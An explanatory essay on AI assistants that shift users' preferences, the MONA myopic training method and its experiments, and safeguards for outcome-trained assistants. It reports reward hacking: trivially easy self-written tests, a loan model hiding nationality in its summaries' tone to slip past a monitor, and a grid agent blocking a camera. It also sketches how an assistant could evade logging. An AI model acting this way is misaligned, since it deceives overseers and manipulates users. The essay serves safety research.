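Reinforcement learning usually models a person as having one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let that function change over time, partly because of what the AI does, and ask which version of it the system should optimise.

| Whose judgement counts | What an assistant could do to Maya |
|---|---|
| Maya's at each moment | Upset her now if this makes her easier to please later |
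| Maya's at the start | Keep pursuing eight hours of sleep after she has decided that evenings with friends matter more |
| Maya's at the end | Persuade her that six hours was what she wanted all along |

The paper's example for the first row is Bob, who doesn't want his assistant to show him conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present judgement, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. After three steps the total is +100. Under this objective, the assistant does best over any period longer than two steps by converting Bob and continuing to show him conspiracy theories.

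Sticking to the initial judgement would protect Bob, but not someone who starts out with harmful wishes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

They compare eight objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each objective either leads to influence the person might object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal choice. For example, if the objective counts a judgement of Maya's that the assistant can change, the assistant may score higher by changing it. But the assistant can hardly advise her if the objective rules out all influence that a past or future version of Maya might reject, because good advice also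 changes what people want.

The numbers don't show which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical example can describe harmful or welcome influence, depending on the situation it is taken to represent. If Maya stops worrying about her hours of sleep, the assistant may have cured an unhelpful obsession or talked her out of a reasonable goal, and her ratings would rise in both cases. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people help each other acceptably well without a theory that settles such questions.

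They also examine how far ahead the system plans. If it plans far enough ahead, optimising the user's momentary judgements will nearly always reward influencing the user, because the influence has time to make later judgements more favourable. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but can create others.

### Training only on the next step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to shorten the period without making the assistant short-sighted. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Developers train the system only on the reward for its current step, and an overseer adds a score for how useful that step is likely to be in the long run:

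ordinary training: reward now + expected sum of later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of this step

Suppose Maya's assistant proposes a goal this week, and its reward in each of the next nine weeks is the share of nights on which she meets that goal. If she would meet a midnight bedtime on 90% of nights and a goal of seven hours' sleep on 40%, the expected totals are 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 and 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, so ordinary training favours the bedtime. Under MONA, the rewards from those nine weeks don't count towards this week's choice. If the overseer thinks seven hours would do Maya more good and scores that goal 0.8, compared with 0.3 for the bedtime, the assistant learns to propose seven hours.

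Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings where a model can earn reward by cheating over several steps. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better programs.

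In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

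The third was a simple grid where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game after one box, but agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in a second box. The MONA agent pushed in only one, as intended.

In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on what happened when a second model, which didn't learn, finished the task. The first model quickly learned to pass nationality to the second through the tone of its summary, and the cheating came back. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual results.

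As Farquhar and colleagues note, this conflicts with the hindsight training that improved the shopping chatbots described earlier. But each method addresses a problem that the other doesn't. Hindsight training removes the reward for telling a customer that a television is 8K when it isn't. MONA can't do that, because a pleasing lie takes only one step and may fool the overseer. MONA does remove the incentive to use one step to set up a better score later, an incentive that hindsight training can strengthen.

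### What MONA gives up

The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it. They therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is usually enough, but intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

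The strongest argument for outcome training is that it might find good strategies that look bad at first. Silver and Sutton expect the best strategies to include steps that bring no immediate benefit or even do short-term harm. For example, Maya might sleep best in the long run after two weeks of going to bed much later than usual. An overseer who had never seen this work would probably rate it poorly, while an assistant trained on months of outcomes might discover it.

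But Go has an exact definition of winning. When the measure is imperfect, a strange plan with a high score may be brilliant or exploit a mistake in the measure, and the overseer often can't tell which. Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably need long-term goals, and he finds MONA too limiting for that. But he thinks it is dangerous as well as useful for an AI to be able to carry out long plans that people don't understand.

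For bedtime advice, I expect the assistant to lose little by giving up such plans, because the overseer can still learn from outcomes. If a randomised trial shows that two weeks of late nights help people like Maya, the overseer can approve of them from then on. The assistant loses only plans too intricate for anyone to test or explain. A system that designs new medicines might lose much more.

The overseer should learn from earlier trials or from other people's results. If developers updated it every month with the results of this assistant's own advice, a trick that inflated March's figures would get more approval in April, and the assistant would again be rewarded for outcomes, only with a delay.

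There is little evidence so far about overseers that have to learn what to approve. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reused the grid with the camera. The data released with the original experiments show cheating in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none with MONA and a perfect overseer. Heath checked these figures but did not repeat the training. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple models trained to predict intended behaviour and cheating.

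| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety because the agent usually failed at the task. An agent that can't push one box into a hole has few chances to cheat by using two. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

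### Safeguards for an assistant that learns from outcomes

Developers can protect the record of outcomes without solving any of these theoretical problems. Maya's watch could write to a log that she and the assistant can both read but the assistant can't change. If the assistant reported three bad nights as "no data", she could find out by checking the log. The log should also record each goal with its date, so that changing the goal from seven hours of sleep to a midnight bedtime doesn't look like a sudden improvement.

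Protecting a log from edits doesn't make its contents true. The agent on the grid never edited a record, because blocking the camera was enough. Maya's assistant could suggest that she charge her watch on nights when it expects her to sleep badly, so those nights go unrecorded. It could also cheer her up just before she rates her morning. A separate program should ask for her rating in fixed words, at a time the assistant can't choose, and count missing nights as missing.

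Maya should also be able to read and correct her user model. If an entry reads "content with six hours," she can object that she is merely resigned to it. This works for written notes, but she can't inspect beliefs spread across a language model's parameters. Reviewing entries also works less well if the assistant has changed her mind, because she will then agree with the new entry. Showing her the old and new goals together, with the conversations between them, would at least let her judge how her goal changed as well as the result.

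Another safeguard is to separate the part of the assistant that predicts outcomes from the part that chooses advice. Developers would train the predictor only to match the protected record, and the adviser could not alter the predictor's training data. Developers could then use the record of a bad night to correct the predictor without giving the adviser an incentive to hide that night.

But the adviser can still exploit the predictor's mistakes, as the first loan model exploited the second. What the predictor forecasts also matters. Farquhar and colleagues consider using a prediction market as the overseer in the loan task. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward, so the overseer would inadvertently approve the cheating. If developers use the predictor to forecast only Maya's rating, even a perfect predictor will favour the leading question. They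 need to forecast how well she will sleep, and check the forecast against something the adviser didn't influence.

Separation doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions either, because hearing an honest forecast of a bad night can still keep Maya awake. To detect this, the assistant has to withhold its forecast on some randomly chosen nights and compare them with the nights when it tells her. If hearing forecasts of bad nights lowers her chance of a good night from 55% to 20%, about 26 nights of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The assistant doesn't need this trial if it never tells her its forecasts.
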